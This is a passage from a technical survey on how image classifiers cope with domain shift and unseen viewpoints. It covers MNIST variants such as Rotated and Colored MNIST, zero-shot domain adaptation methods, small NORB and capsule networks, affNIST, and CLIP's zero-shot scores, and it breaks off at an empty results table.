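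| Source of the digits | USPS, SVHN | Digits from envelopes or house fronts | No |
| Classes | EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten letters or pieces of clothing | Yes |

A short program can produce the changes in angle, background, colour and image quality from the original MNIST images. For MNIST-M, as Wang and Jiang describe in *Conditional Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks for Zero-Shot Domain Adaptation* (2020), the program cuts a random patch from a colour photograph, subtracts the digit image from it pixel by pixel, and keeps the absolute value of each difference. This leaves the photograph unchanged where the digit image is black and inverts its colours where the digit image is white, so the digit appears as a colour-inverted stroke on a busy background. MNIST-C applies the kinds of damage used in ImageNet-C to MNIST images. affNIST combines rotation with shifts, stretches and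 other distortions, which makes it closer to a test of viewpoint.

USPS and SVHN differ from MNIST in many properties at once, and nobody designed those differences. USPS consists of digits scanned from American envelopes, which look much like MNIST digits. *E-ADDA* (2022) notes that, without adaptation, a network trained on MNIST does better on USPS than a network trained on SVHN does on MNIST. The paper's own method, which also trains on unlabelled target images, scored about 95.4% in both cases. The difficulty of a pair of domains therefore depends on what information about the target a method may use.

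EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the only sets in the table that contain unseen classes. The usual letters version of EMNIST has 124,800 training images and 20,800 test images in 26 classes, with capital and small letters merged. Fashion-MNIST has ten kinds of clothing, such as sandals and coats, and matches MNIST in image size and number of images. A zero-shot test on either set also needs a description of each class. If researchers train a new network on the letters, the letters are no longer unseen classes.

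### Leaving one angle out

Researchers usually evaluate networks on Rotated MNIST with a procedure called leave-one-domain-out. The standard version of the dataset has six domains, with digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. Researchers train a network on five domains and test it on the sixth, then repeat the process with a new network until they have tested on each angle once. This gives six scores, which papers often average.

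The average combines two different problems. When the held-out angle is 30 degrees, the network has trained on digits at 15 and 45 degrees. The main stroke of a 1 at 30 degrees lies between directions the network has already learned to classify as a 1, so it only has to interpolate. When the held-out angle is 75 degrees, the stroke leans further than almost any in the training images, so the network has to extrapolate. The nearest training angle is 15 degrees away in both cases, but 30 degrees has training angles on both sides and 75 degrees has them on only one.

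The interpolation is between angles, not pixel values. Averaging the pixels of a digit at 15 degrees and the same digit at 45 degrees gives a faint double image, not the digit at 30 degrees. The network therefore has to learn features that change smoothly as a digit turns, but the procedure does not guarantee that it will.

In *Zero-shot Domain Adaptation without Domain Semantic Descriptors*, Kumagai and Iwata (2018) reported accuracy for each held-out angle. They used 1,000 images per angle and a small network with one hidden layer.

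| Held-out angle | Nearest training angles | Ordinary network | Kumagai and Iwata's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15° | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| 15° | 0° and 30° | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| 30° | 15° and 45° | 88.4% | 91.2% |
| 45° | 30° and 60° | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| 60° | 45° and 75° | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| 75° | 60° | 75.7% | 80.1% |

The results at five of the six angles fit the explanation that extrapolation is harder. The ordinary network scored between 88% and 92% at 15, 30 and 60 degrees, and between 71% and 76% at 0 and 75 degrees. But it scored only 75.2% at 45 degrees, which has training angles on both sides. Kumagai and Iwata do not explain this result. All four methods they tested did badly at 45 degrees, so the cause is probably something about those images rather than a weakness of one method. Until someone finds the cause, the low scores at 0 and 75 degrees are only weak evidence that extrapolation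 is harder, because the network can score just as low at an angle in the middle.

Their own method resembles the hypernetworks described earlier. One network processes all the unlabelled images from the held-out angle, averages the results and turns the average into a short list of numbers that represents the domain. Another network turns this list into the weights of the final layer. When the researchers plotted a version with only two numbers per list, the domains lay in order of angle. The point for 30 degrees fell between those for 15 and 45 degrees, although the network had never trained on that angle.

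The method averaged 85.4% over the six angles, compared with 81.9% for the ordinary network, but it needs a set of target images before it can classify any of them. The ordinary network needs no target images, so its scores meet the strictest meaning of zero-shot. CCSA, an older method that trains a network to give digits of the same class similar features at every angle, doesn't need them either, but it averaged 81.0%, slightly less than the ordinary network.

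Researchers use the name Rotated MNIST for different tests. *Moment Alignment* (2025) describes a version with the same six angles but 70,000 images, and other researchers have used angles up to 80 degrees in steps of 10. The amount of training data and the gaps between angles both affect the test's difficulty, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

### Learning a shift from an unrelated task

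Suppose a developer has labelled grey digits and needs a network that can read coloured ones, but has no coloured digits. *Zero-Shot Deep Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Wu and Ernst, 2017) proposes a method, ZDDA, that learns the relation between grey and coloured images from something else, such as clothing. It needs pairs of images that show the same garment in grey and in colour.

The method uses two feature extractors, $g_{\text{grey}}$ and $g_{\text{colour}}$. The researchers first train $g_{\text{colour}}$ to classify coloured clothing and then freeze it. Next, they train $g_{\text{grey}}$ so that the two extractors give nearly the same features for the two versions of each garment, by reducing

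$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \lVert g_{\text{grey}}(x) - g_{\text{colour}}(x') \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the grey image and $x'$ the coloured one. They then train $g_{\text{grey}}$ further, together with a final layer $h$, to classify labelled grey digits while still matching the clothing pairs. To read a coloured digit, they connect the parts in a combination that never occurred in training and compute $h(g_{\text{colour}}(x))$. This works if the two extractors also agree about digits, which neither of them has had to do for a coloured digit.

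On MNIST-M, a network trained only on grey digits scored 39.0%. ZDDA scored 73.2% when it learned the relation from clothing images, 92.0% with letters from NIST (a large collection of handwriting), and 94.8% with letters from EMNIST. The same kind of network trained on labelled MNIST-M digits scored 97.3%. Learning from clothing images closed about 59% of the gap between no adaptation and full training, and learning from EMNIST letters closed about 96%.

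The headline result, 94.8%, is evidence of transfer from an unrelated task only if letters are unrelated to digits. Peng and colleagues measured relatedness by comparing the meanings of the class names, and found letters and digits about as similar as animals and fruit. But the network processes shapes, and letters and digits both consist of pen strokes. A capital O looks like a zero, and the letters in EMNIST come from the same NIST handwriting archive as the digits in MNIST. A $g_{\text{colour}}$ trained on letters has learned to find pen strokes against a photographic background, which is most of what it needs for coloured digits. The 73.2% from clothing is better evidence of such transfer.

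Later methods tried to remove some of ZDDA's requirements. Wang and Jiang's CoCoGAN does not need exact pairs. It learns from separate sets of grey and coloured images to generate coloured digits, then trains a classifier on the generated digits. A follow-up, *Adversarial Learning for Zero-shot Domain Adaptation* (2020), instead learns how the features of grey and coloured images differ in the unrelated task and imposes the same difference on digits.

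Liu and Ozay (2021), in *Task Guided Representation Learning using Compositional Models for Zero-shot Domain Adaptation*, return to pairs but use one network with separate first layers for grey and coloured images, shared middle layers, and separate last layers for digits and for the other task. At test time, they join the first layers for coloured images to the last layers for digits. Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Zero-shot domain adaptation based on dual-level mix and contrast*, blend grey digits with coloured images from the other task, so that training includes images partway between the domains and tasks.

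The table gives accuracy on coloured MNIST digits for each choice of the other task.

| Method | Clothing | NIST letters | EMNIST letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDDA, Peng and colleagues | 73.2% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| CoCoGAN, Wang and Jiang | 78.1% | 92.4% | 95.6% |
| *Adversarial Learning for Zero-shot Domain Adaptation* | 81.2% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| TG-ZDA, Liu and Ozay | 95.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| DMCL, Yu and Sakuma | 76.6% | 89.2% | 80.9% |

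TG-ZDA has a large lead, especially on clothing, but some of it comes from a stronger network. ZDDA used LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, while Liu and Ozay used a much deeper one. TG-ZDA's 99.0% is higher than LeNet's score after training on labelled coloured digits, so the adaptation method cannot be the only cause. Liu and Ozay's network also rescales each image's features using that image's own mean and spread, which removes much of the effect of colour and contrast before adaptation begins. A fair comparison would run all five methods on the same network.

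The newest method in the table scored below the original ZDDA with both sets of letters. Yu and Sakuma also reran a rival method with its authors' code and got worse results than those in its paper. Small differences between published scores on this test are therefore poor evidence that one method is better than another.

### Colored MNIST

In most MNIST variants, the target images look different but each digit keeps its label. Colored MNIST also changes how the label depends on the image. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to distinguish networks that use a digit's shape from networks that use its colour.

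"Invariant Risk Minimization" builds its Colored MNIST dataset in three steps. Each digit first gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A program then flips this label with probability 25% to produce the final label. Finally, the program colours the digit to match its final label (red for 1, green for 0) with probability $1 - p$, and picks the other colour with probability $p$. The two training domains use $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, and the test domain uses $p = 0.9$.

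A rule that uses only shape can predict the provisional label but not the random flips, so its accuracy is at most 75% in every domain. A rule that uses only colour is right with probability $1 - p$, so its accuracy is 80% and 90% in the two training domains (85% on average) and 10% in the test domain.

Using shape as well as colour does not improve predictions in training. At the average training value, $p = 0.15$, the colour is right and the shape wrong with probability $0.85 \times 0.25 = 0.2125$, while the shape is right and the colour wrong with probability $0.15 \times 0.75 = 0.1125$. When the two disagree, as they do for a green 7, the best guess therefore always follows the colour. A network can ignore shape entirely and still make the best possible predictions for its training domains.

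The right answer for the same image also changes between training and test. A red 7 has the label 1 with a probability of about 94% in the training domains but only 25% in the test domain. Colored MNIST therefore breaks the covariate shift assumption that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The shape rule is the best rule that works equally well in every domain, but it is not the best one for the test domain. A network given the information that the link between colour and label is reversed there could use colour to score 90%.

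In the experiments, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test. No general rule could score above 85% on the training domains, so the network must have memorised some of the random flips. Its test score was slightly better than the pure colour rule's 10%, presumably because it made some use of shape. A network that received only grey versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test, close to the limit of 75%.

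Arjovsky and colleagues' training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features that support the same best final classifier in every training domain. Shape meets this requirement because it predicts the label 75% of the time in both training domains, whereas colour does so 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. IRM scored 70.8% on the training domains and 66.9% on the test, so it had mostly learned to ignore colour without being told to.

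Later work found that this success is fragile. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the published IRM code to other colourings of MNIST, including one with two training domains where two colours appeared in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a network given grey images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tested versions where colour is the reliable clue and shape is the unreliable one, and IRM's failure was clearest there.

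The way researchers choose a method's settings can also remove its advantage. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) compares results from DomainBed, a common testing framework, with settings chosen for the best accuracy on held-out images from the source domains. On reversed colours, IRM scored 10.2%, ordinary training scored 10.0%, and none of the 14 established methods in the comparison exceeded 10.5%. As calculated above, ignoring colour lowers source accuracy from about 85% to 75%, so choosing settings by source accuracy rules out the ones that would have worked on the test.

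The new method in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* scored 76.0% under the same rule, about 66 percentage points higher than the older methods. It trains the final classifier against a series of imagined target domains, each consistent with the source data but chosen to make the current classifier fail. Chance could explain why the score is slightly above the shape rule's theoretical 75%.

### Changing the strength of the shift

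Most of these tests use a shift of fixed size. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the size by adding random noise to MNIST at ten evenly spaced levels. The standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.8 at level 10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained networks on clean digits and on level 1, using ordinary training and more than 20 domain generalisation methods, and then tested them at every level.

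Accuracy could fall sharply from one level to the next. For each method, the researchers picked the three networks that did best at level 4. The small convolutional networks with ordinary training averaged 77.8% at level 4, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. ResNet-50, a much larger network, did better, but its accuracy also fell steeply, from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8%.

A test at one level can also hide large differences between methods. On ResNet-50, spectral decoupling scored 97.8% at level 4, almost the same as ordinary training. At level 6, it scored 76.5%, nearly 22 points more than ordinary training. On the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4, with 94.1% against 93.2%, but more than ten points behind at level 6. A researcher who tested only level 4 might recommend the worse method for noisier images.

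Li and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on different features. Their visualisations showed that networks trained in the ordinary way used small local details of the digits, while those trained with CAD used more of the overall shape. Both kinds of feature identify clean digits very well, but noise destroys the small details first.

They also tested whether training on a strong shift protects a network against milder ones. It generally did for noise, but not for rotation. Networks trained on both upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse at the smallest angles than networks trained on upright digits alone. One plausible reason is that noise gradually removes information, so whatever remains visible at a high noise level is also visible at a lower one. Rotation instead moves the strokes, so features that work for a digit at 0 and 80 degrees may not work at 20.

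A single accuracy figure for "noise" or "rotation" therefore describes one point on a curve of accuracy against the strength of the change. MNIST makes it easy to measure the whole curve. This is rarely possible with natural photographs, because a photographer can't capture the same street scene in ten exact strengths of fog.

### When the experimenter knows the transformation

Researchers still use these sets, often to check how a new method works before trying it on photographs. *Moment Alignment* includes both Colored and Rotated MNIST among its tests. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines them into Rotated-Colored MNIST, where each domain has its own angle and its own link between colour and label. The paper uses this "controlled diagnostic" to find out whether a method keeps using shape as the training domains become more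 varied, or discards useful information while searching for features that all the domains share.

An artificial shift is useful because the experimenter knows the cause of every failure and often the best possible score. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a method that averaged 68.5% over the three domains of Colored MNIST. The paper can reasonably describe this as close to perfect because a classifier that relies on digit shape cannot exceed 75% there, although 68.5% would be a terrible result on ordinary MNIST. No such limit is known for most collections of photographs, so the same score on one of them could mean either that the method is poor or that the images are ambiguous.

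Knowing what changes also makes success less informative. Anyone who knows that only the colour changes can solve Colored MNIST by converting the images to grey, without any theory of invariance. A method may also rely on a less obvious assumption about the shift. Yu and Sakuma scored 94.6% on MNIST digits with black and white swapped, using clothing as the other task, but only 76.6% on coloured digits. They attribute the difference to the swap being a simple linear change, which suits blending two images particularly well. Such a success shows that the method works when its assumption about the shift is true, but not how often that assumption holds outside the laboratory.

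The method in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* gained about 66 points on reversed colours, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. It averaged 84.6%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. The paper suggests that pictures in PACS differ more in style than in the kind of misleading clue the method was built to handle. On OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, the method beat its best rival by 0.6 points.

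ZDDA and its successors face a similar problem. Wang and Jiang state that their method assumes the transformation from source to target is the same for both tasks. This holds for MNIST-M and the coloured clothing images because the same program coloured both. Yu and Sakuma give a more practical example, in which two hospitals with different scanners share images of a common disease, and one of them also has images of a rare disease. The developer would use the images of the common disease to learn how the scanners differ, then apply that to the rare one. But the scanners may not differ in the same way for both diseases, and tests on coloured digits cannot show whether they do.

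Peng and colleagues also tested their method, ZDDA, on a natural pair of domains, depth images and colour photographs of rooms. No simple formula converts one into the other. In recognising ten kinds of scene, a network trained on depth images scored 31.6% on the colour photographs, ZDDA raised this to 43.2%, and training on labelled colour photographs gave 63.7%. ZDDA closed about 36% of the gap, compared with 96% for digits with the help of EMNIST letters. The scene task had only 89 labelled training images per class, so a shortage of data may explain part of the difference.

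## What do NORB and other unseen-viewpoint tests measure?

Tests of unseen viewpoints need pictures of each object from many recorded angles. When a camera moves around a solid object, some surfaces disappear from view and others appear, so two photographs of the same toy car may look very different. A short program can't compute the back of the car from a picture of the front. It can rotate an MNIST digit, because turning the digit moves its strokes but hides none of them.

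### Fifty toys on a turntable

NORB is an early collection of this kind. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, photographed ten toys in each of five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Each toy stood on a turntable in front of two cameras, mounted 7.5 cm apart on a movable arm, so every shot is a stereo pair. A computer turned the table to change the azimuth (the side of the toy that faces the cameras) and moved the arm to change the elevation (the cameras' angle above the horizontal). It also lit each toy with six combinations of four lamps.

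*THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0* (Huang and LeCun, 2005) describes a smaller version of NORB with 18 azimuths, 20 degrees apart, and 9 elevations, from 30 to 70 degrees. With six lighting conditions, that makes 972 stereo pairs per toy (18 × 9 × 6) and 48,600 in total.

In ordinary photographs, a network can often recognise an aeroplane by the sky around it. LeCun and colleagues removed such clues. They painted every toy the same bright green and used grey images, which eliminated differences in colour and texture. They also cut out each toy with its shadow and placed it on a plain background. They rescaled the toys because most of the planes were larger than the people.

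Only an outline and some shading remain, and these depend on the toy's shape, the camera angle and the lighting. Every toy appears in every combination of angle and lighting, so neither helps predict the category. A network can use only shape, which it has to recognise despite large changes in how the toy looks.

### New toys or new viewpoints

In the standard split of small NORB, a network trains on five toys from each category and is tested on the other five, at the same elevations, azimuths and lightings. In 2004, LeCun and colleagues' convolutional network misclassified 6.6% of images on this kind of test, where guessing would give an error rate of 80%. Even a method that copied the label of the most similar training image, compared pixel by pixel, had an error rate of only 18.4%. The training set contained other toys at the same camera height and under the same lamps, which probably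 helped.

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) used the same photographs to test networks on new viewpoints. In one experiment, they trained networks on the six azimuths from 300 through 0 to 40 degrees and tested them on the other twelve, from 60 to 280. In another, they trained on the three lowest elevations (30, 35 and 40 degrees) and tested on the six higher ones. Both times, they trained on a third of the training set, or 8,100 stereo pairs.

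The test images in these experiments showed the held-out toys, so both the toys and the viewpoints were new. To separate the two effects, Hinton and colleagues also measured the error rate on the held-out toys at the training viewpoints. The increase from that error rate to the one at new viewpoints measures the effect of changing the viewpoint.

The new elevations are all 5 to 30 degrees outside the training range, so the network has to extrapolate. The middle angles in Rotated MNIST, by contrast, lie between training angles. The new azimuths are 20 to 120 degrees from the nearest training azimuth.

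But the azimuth test is less strict than it appears, because some of the "new" azimuths may show a side already seen in training. LeCun and colleagues started each toy in a different position, so an azimuth of 0 degrees might show one animal facing left and another facing partly to the right. The five training toys in a category may therefore show more sides between them than a single range of 100 degrees would. Elevation doesn't have this problem because each camera height gives the same elevation for every toy.

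### How capsules are meant to handle a new viewpoint

Hinton and colleagues wanted to know whether capsule networks handle new viewpoints better than ordinary convolutional networks do. A capsule is a group of values that represents one object or part of an object. In their version, capsule $i$ has an activation, which represents the probability that the part is present, and a $4 \times 4$ pose matrix $M_i$, which can represent the part's position and orientation relative to the camera.

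Suppose one capsule represents a car's wheel and another its roof. Each predicts the pose of the whole car by multiplying its own pose by a learned matrix,

$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij},$$

where $W_{ij}$ represents how part $i$ relates to object $j$. If the predictions from the wheel and the roof agree, the network activates the car capsule. The procedure that looks for clusters of matching predictions is called routing.

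In this scheme, a change of viewpoint multiplies the pose of every part by the same matrix $T$. The new predictions are

$$(T M_i) W_{ij} = T (M_i W_{ij}),$$

so they all change in the same way and still agree. The learned matrices $W_{ij}$ don't need to change, because a wheel stays in the same place on a car wherever the camera is. The weak point is that the network must first work out each $M_i$ from the pixels. It does this with ordinary learned layers, which may fail on an unfamiliar view.

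### Matching the networks first

On the standard split, the capsule network had an error rate of 1.8% and the convolutional network had one of 5.2%. A lower error rate at new viewpoints might therefore show only that the capsule network was better at recognising toys from any angle. To rule this out, Hinton and colleagues stopped training the capsule network when its error rate at familiar viewpoints matched the convolutional network's. Any difference at new viewpoints then had to come from how well each network handled the change of angle.

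Later researchers repeated the test with other capsule designs. *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Leontidis and Kollias, 2019) changed the routing to track uncertainty about each cluster, which prevents a cluster from shrinking onto a single prediction. *Quaternion Capsule Networks* (Özcan, Kınlı and Kıraç, 2020) replaced the pose matrices with quaternions, which represent 3D rotations compactly. The table gives the error rates.

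| Network | Familiar azimuths | New azimuths | Familiar elevations | New elevations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Hinton and colleagues | 3.7% | 20.0% | 4.3% | 17.8% |
| Capsules, Hinton and colleagues | 3.7% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 12.3% |
| Variational capsules, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues | 3.7% | 11.3% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Quaternion capsules, Özcan and colleagues | 3.7% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 11.5% |

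The original capsule network made about 30% fewer errors at new viewpoints than the convolutional network. But its error rate still more than tripled when the azimuth changed, so its accuracy depended heavily on viewpoint. Even the quaternion network made about twice as many errors at new azimuths as at familiar ones.

The differences between capsule designs are harder to interpret. When De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues ran Hinton's routing method inside their own network, its error rate was 12.7% at new azimuths and 12.0% at new elevations, so some of their improvement came from the rest of the network or its training, not from the new routing. Özcan and colleagues also reran Hinton's method and got an error rate of 15.8% at new elevations, 3.5 points worse than the original result. That gap is much larger than the 0.8 points that separate the three capsule designs in the last column.

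Other attempts to reproduce the work had similar trouble. In *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"* (2019), a small network had an error rate of 4.6% at best on the standard split, compared with 2.2% in Hinton and colleagues' paper. Another design, from *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021), had error rates of 13.1% at new azimuths and 13.4% at new elevations, about the same as the 2018 network.

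The quaternion network's 7.5% is the best result, but it may not be directly comparable. Özcan and colleagues say they matched the networks on the training set, whereas Hinton and colleagues matched them on held-out toys at familiar angles. The quaternion network also uses more layers to estimate poses.

The small number of toys limits all these comparisons. The test set has 24,300 stereo pairs but only 25 toys, so each toy accounts for 4% of the images. Misclassifying one toy from most angles could lower a network's accuracy by more than the two-point gap between the original and variational capsules at new azimuths.

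### affNIST and a stronger baseline

A simpler test of capsule networks uses flat digits. affNIST applies random affine transformations to MNIST images, meaning transformations of the form

$$x' = Ax + b,$$

where $x$ is a position in the image, the matrix $A$ rotates, stretches or slants the digit, and $b$ moves it. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. According to the dataset's official page, *affNIST*, the rotation is at most 20 degrees either way and the height and width each change by up to 20%. The slant is also small, enough to tilt a horizontal line by at most about 11 degrees. The digit can appear anywhere in a 40-by-40 image as long as all of it fits.

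The changes in affNIST resemble how a sheet of paper changes shape in a distant camera's image when someone tilts it. They never reveal a hidden surface, so affNIST tests only viewpoint changes for flat objects.

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained an earlier kind of capsule network, CapsNet, on ordinary MNIST digits placed at random positions. The training data therefore included changes of position, but it included rotation, stretching and slanting only through natural variation in handwriting. They stopped training when CapsNet and a convolutional network both reached about 99.2% accuracy on untransformed digits. On affNIST, which adds rotation, stretching and slanting, CapsNet scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%.

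Later experiments undermined the explanation for this result. In *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, Gu and Tresp (2019) removed the routing procedure, which was supposed to explain the advantage, and made the capsules share their transformation matrices. With both changes, the score rose to 93.21%.

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) then showed that the original comparison used a weak convolutional network. That network ended in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position in the image. Gu and colleagues built a simple convolutional network that instead averages each filter's output over the whole image. It scored 94.11% on affNIST at the same accuracy on ordinary digits, with less than half as many weights as CapsNet.

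Filter size also mattered. CapsNet used filters 9 pixels wide, while the convolutional network it was compared with used 5-pixel filters. With 3-pixel filters in both networks, CapsNet scored 61.4% and the original convolutional design scored 64.6%. With 11-pixel filters, CapsNet reached 86.8%. Much of the reported advantage of capsules therefore came from unrelated design choices such as filter size.

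Some capsule networks have outperformed convolutional ones on transformed images. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reached 96.9% on affNIST after matching accuracy on ordinary digits, above the simple convolutional network's score. *RobCaps* (2023) found that a deeper capsule network held up much better than a convolutional one on transformed versions of MNIST, small colour photographs and traffic signs, although the two had similar accuracy on the originals. Neither result isolates the contribution of capsules as carefully as Gu and colleagues' experiments, which changed one component at a time.

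The same doubt applies to NORB, because the convolutional network tested there also ended in a large fully connected layer, although Hinton and colleagues searched extensively for good settings. Averaging over positions might help less with toys than with digits, since it doesn't predict what the far side of a truck looks like. The 20.0% error rate is a fair measure of that network, but not of convolutional networks in general.

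### Why capsule networks did not scale

Capsule networks remained mostly limited to small images. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues reported that the best capsule network they could find scored 60.07% on ImageNet, while the best convolutional networks and transformers scored over 90%. To find out why, they trained 121 versions of CapsNet on digits and small photographs and checked whether the capsules worked as intended.

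In a version with five layers of capsules, the connections between the middle layers hardly changed from one image to another, although in theory routing should connect parts to wholes differently for each image. In the experiments, rotating or stretching a digit also changed the capsules' activations, and stronger transformations changed them more. These transformations should change a capsule's pose but not its activation, since the same part is still there.

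Many capsules also stopped working. In the fourth layer, 63% had outputs close to zero for every image. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to the training procedure. Training adjusts a capsule's outgoing weights in proportion to its output, and the training signal that could raise its output is proportional to those weights. Once both are close to zero, neither can recover. Adding layers made the problem worse, and giving every connection the same fixed strength worked better than routing.

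The study concentrates on the 2017 CapsNet. Mitterreiter and colleagues expect similar problems in other designs that use the same kind of routing, but they did not test the 2018 network that did well on NORB's new viewpoints. *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) provides some evidence that capsules can represent viewpoint. On small NORB, pose values changed consistently as the azimuth or elevation changed, even though training used only pixels and category labels. But a network that represents the camera angle in this way can still misclassify a toy seen from an unfamiliar angle.

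### Unseen viewpoints since 2025

Recent tests mostly use larger pre-trained networks and more realistic images. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven image encoders on 15 kinds of real object, including sofas, sinks and toy cats. The task was segmentation, which here meant labelling each part of a picture as one of the 15 kinds or as background. Without changing the encoders' weights, they stored features from labelled pictures taken at some angles, then classified each patch of a new picture by looking up the 30 most similar stored patches.

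In the easiest version, the stored pictures covered 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the test pictures came from the angles halfway between. In the hardest, the stored pictures came only from 0 degrees and the test pictures from 15 to 90. DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without labels, did best. Its overlap score, out of 1, fell from 0.809 in the easiest version to 0.773 in the hardest. Another encoder, TIPS, fell from 0.667 to 0.462, so the models differed much more in the hardest version.

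For all seven encoders, performance fell most over the first small changes of angle and levelled off later. The procedure separates pictures by angle but not by object, so the stored and test pictures can show the same sofa. NORB's standard split does the reverse, with new objects at familiar angles.

The direction of the viewpoint change also matters. *MOO* (2026) tested models that identify individual cattle in computer-generated images, training each model at one elevation and testing it at eight. Performance fell much more when models trained on low views were tested on high views than the other way around. NORB's elevation test also trains on low views and tests on high ones. If the same pattern holds for toys, which nobody has shown, networks would make fewer errors with the split reversed.

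In robotics, a new camera position can make a robot fail at a task it has learned. *G$^3$VLA* (2026) trained robot-control models on simulated views from 16 camera positions and tested them on 8 others. From some low or close positions, the object was partly outside the picture, and the robot had to rely on a second camera on its wrist. A robot could fail in these cases even if it can recognise objects from new angles. NORB avoids this problem because the toy is always fully visible and in the centre of the image.

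*An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) tests robot-control methods on new camera positions from the training range and on positions from a wider range, including unusually high and oblique ones. All the methods it tested did worse on the wider range. A test limited to new positions within the training range would not have shown this drop.

### What is new in each test

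Researchers still use small NORB, partly because its photographs can also be divided by properties other than viewpoint. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) trained on the two medium lighting levels and tested on the two darker and two brighter ones. The lamps stood in different places, so this split probably changes the shadows as well as the brightness.

You can't tell from the word "zero-shot" which training-test split a paper used. *Meta-Representational Predictive Coding* (2025) uses the term for a test on ETH-80, another set of objects photographed from many angles. The test holds out whole objects with all 41 of their views, so the objects are new but the camera angles are the same as in training.

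| Test | New to the network | Familiar from training |
|---|---|---|
| Small NORB, standard split | Toys | Categories, camera settings, lighting |
| Small NORB, viewpoint split | Toys and camera angles | Categories, lighting |
| affNIST, after training on shifted MNIST | Handwritten examples; added rotation, stretching and slant | Digit classes, changes of position |
| ETH-80, whole objects held out | Objects | Categories, camera angles |

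None of these tests introduces a new category, and the table applies only to networks trained on nothing but the dataset's own training images.

Small NORB contains photographs of solid objects, and a file lists the toy, elevation, azimuth and lighting for every stereo pair. This gives evaluators the same control as the artificial MNIST variants. They can also use the file to set a new task, such as naming the camera angle instead of the category.

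That control makes the images less realistic. When LeCun and colleagues placed the toys on cluttered backgrounds with other objects nearby, their convolutional network's error rate rose to 16.7%, and to 39.9% with one camera's image instead of two. The network made these errors even though its training images had the same kinds of clutter and also varied in background, position and size.

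## How do web-trained models score on MNIST and NORB without task training?

The networks in the capsule experiments trained only on digits or toys. CLIP trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and one might expect that variety to make a small grey picture of a digit easy to recognise.

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, given only the names of the ten digits, classified 88.4% of MNIST's test images correctly, while logistic regression on the raw pixels scored 92.5%. Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. For each digit, it multiplies each of an image's 784 pixel values by a learned weight and adds up the results, then picks the digit with the highest total.

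Comparing CLIP with logistic regression is harsh, because logistic regression learned from labelled MNIST images and CLIP did not. A fairer comparison is with the network that Wang and colleagues trained on house numbers, which scored 81.8% on MNIST without any MNIST labels. CLIP scored 88.4%, which is still low for a model that recognized 90.0% of the words in IIIT5K, a set of photographs of single words.

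CLIP did worse on house numbers, scoring 51.0% on a version of SVHN that requires reading the whole street number. That was well below any published result at the time. Radford and colleagues noticed that it struggled with repeated digits and with blurry, low-resolution photographs.

Radford and colleagues also searched CLIP's training data for images like MNIST's handwritten digits and found almost none. Text typed on a computer was common in the data, and CLIP reads it much better than handwritten digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem that networks generalise poorly to unfamiliar kinds of data. It gets around the problem by training on so many kinds of data that most test images will be familiar. They called it "a naive assumption" that this would cover everything.

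The search makes the failure on MNIST more informative than most, since evaluators rarely know whether a web-trained model's training data included similar images. But they can't tell from the score alone which part of the model failed.

### Larger models, uneven scores

OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private, so other researchers rebuilt the model with public data. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained models of the same design on LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. They varied model size, the amount of data and the length of training.

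On ImageNet, the results were predictable. For the best models at each level of computation $C$, the error rate $E$ followed

$$E = \beta\, C^{-0.11},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, so each doubling of computation removed about 7% of the remaining errors. There was no such pattern on MNIST or SVHN. In the table, B, L, H and g are model sizes, from about 150 million weights to 1.4 billion. The number after the slash is the width, in pixels, of the patches into which the model divides an image. All the scores are zero-shot except those in the last column.

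| Model | Training pairs | ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN | MNIST after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
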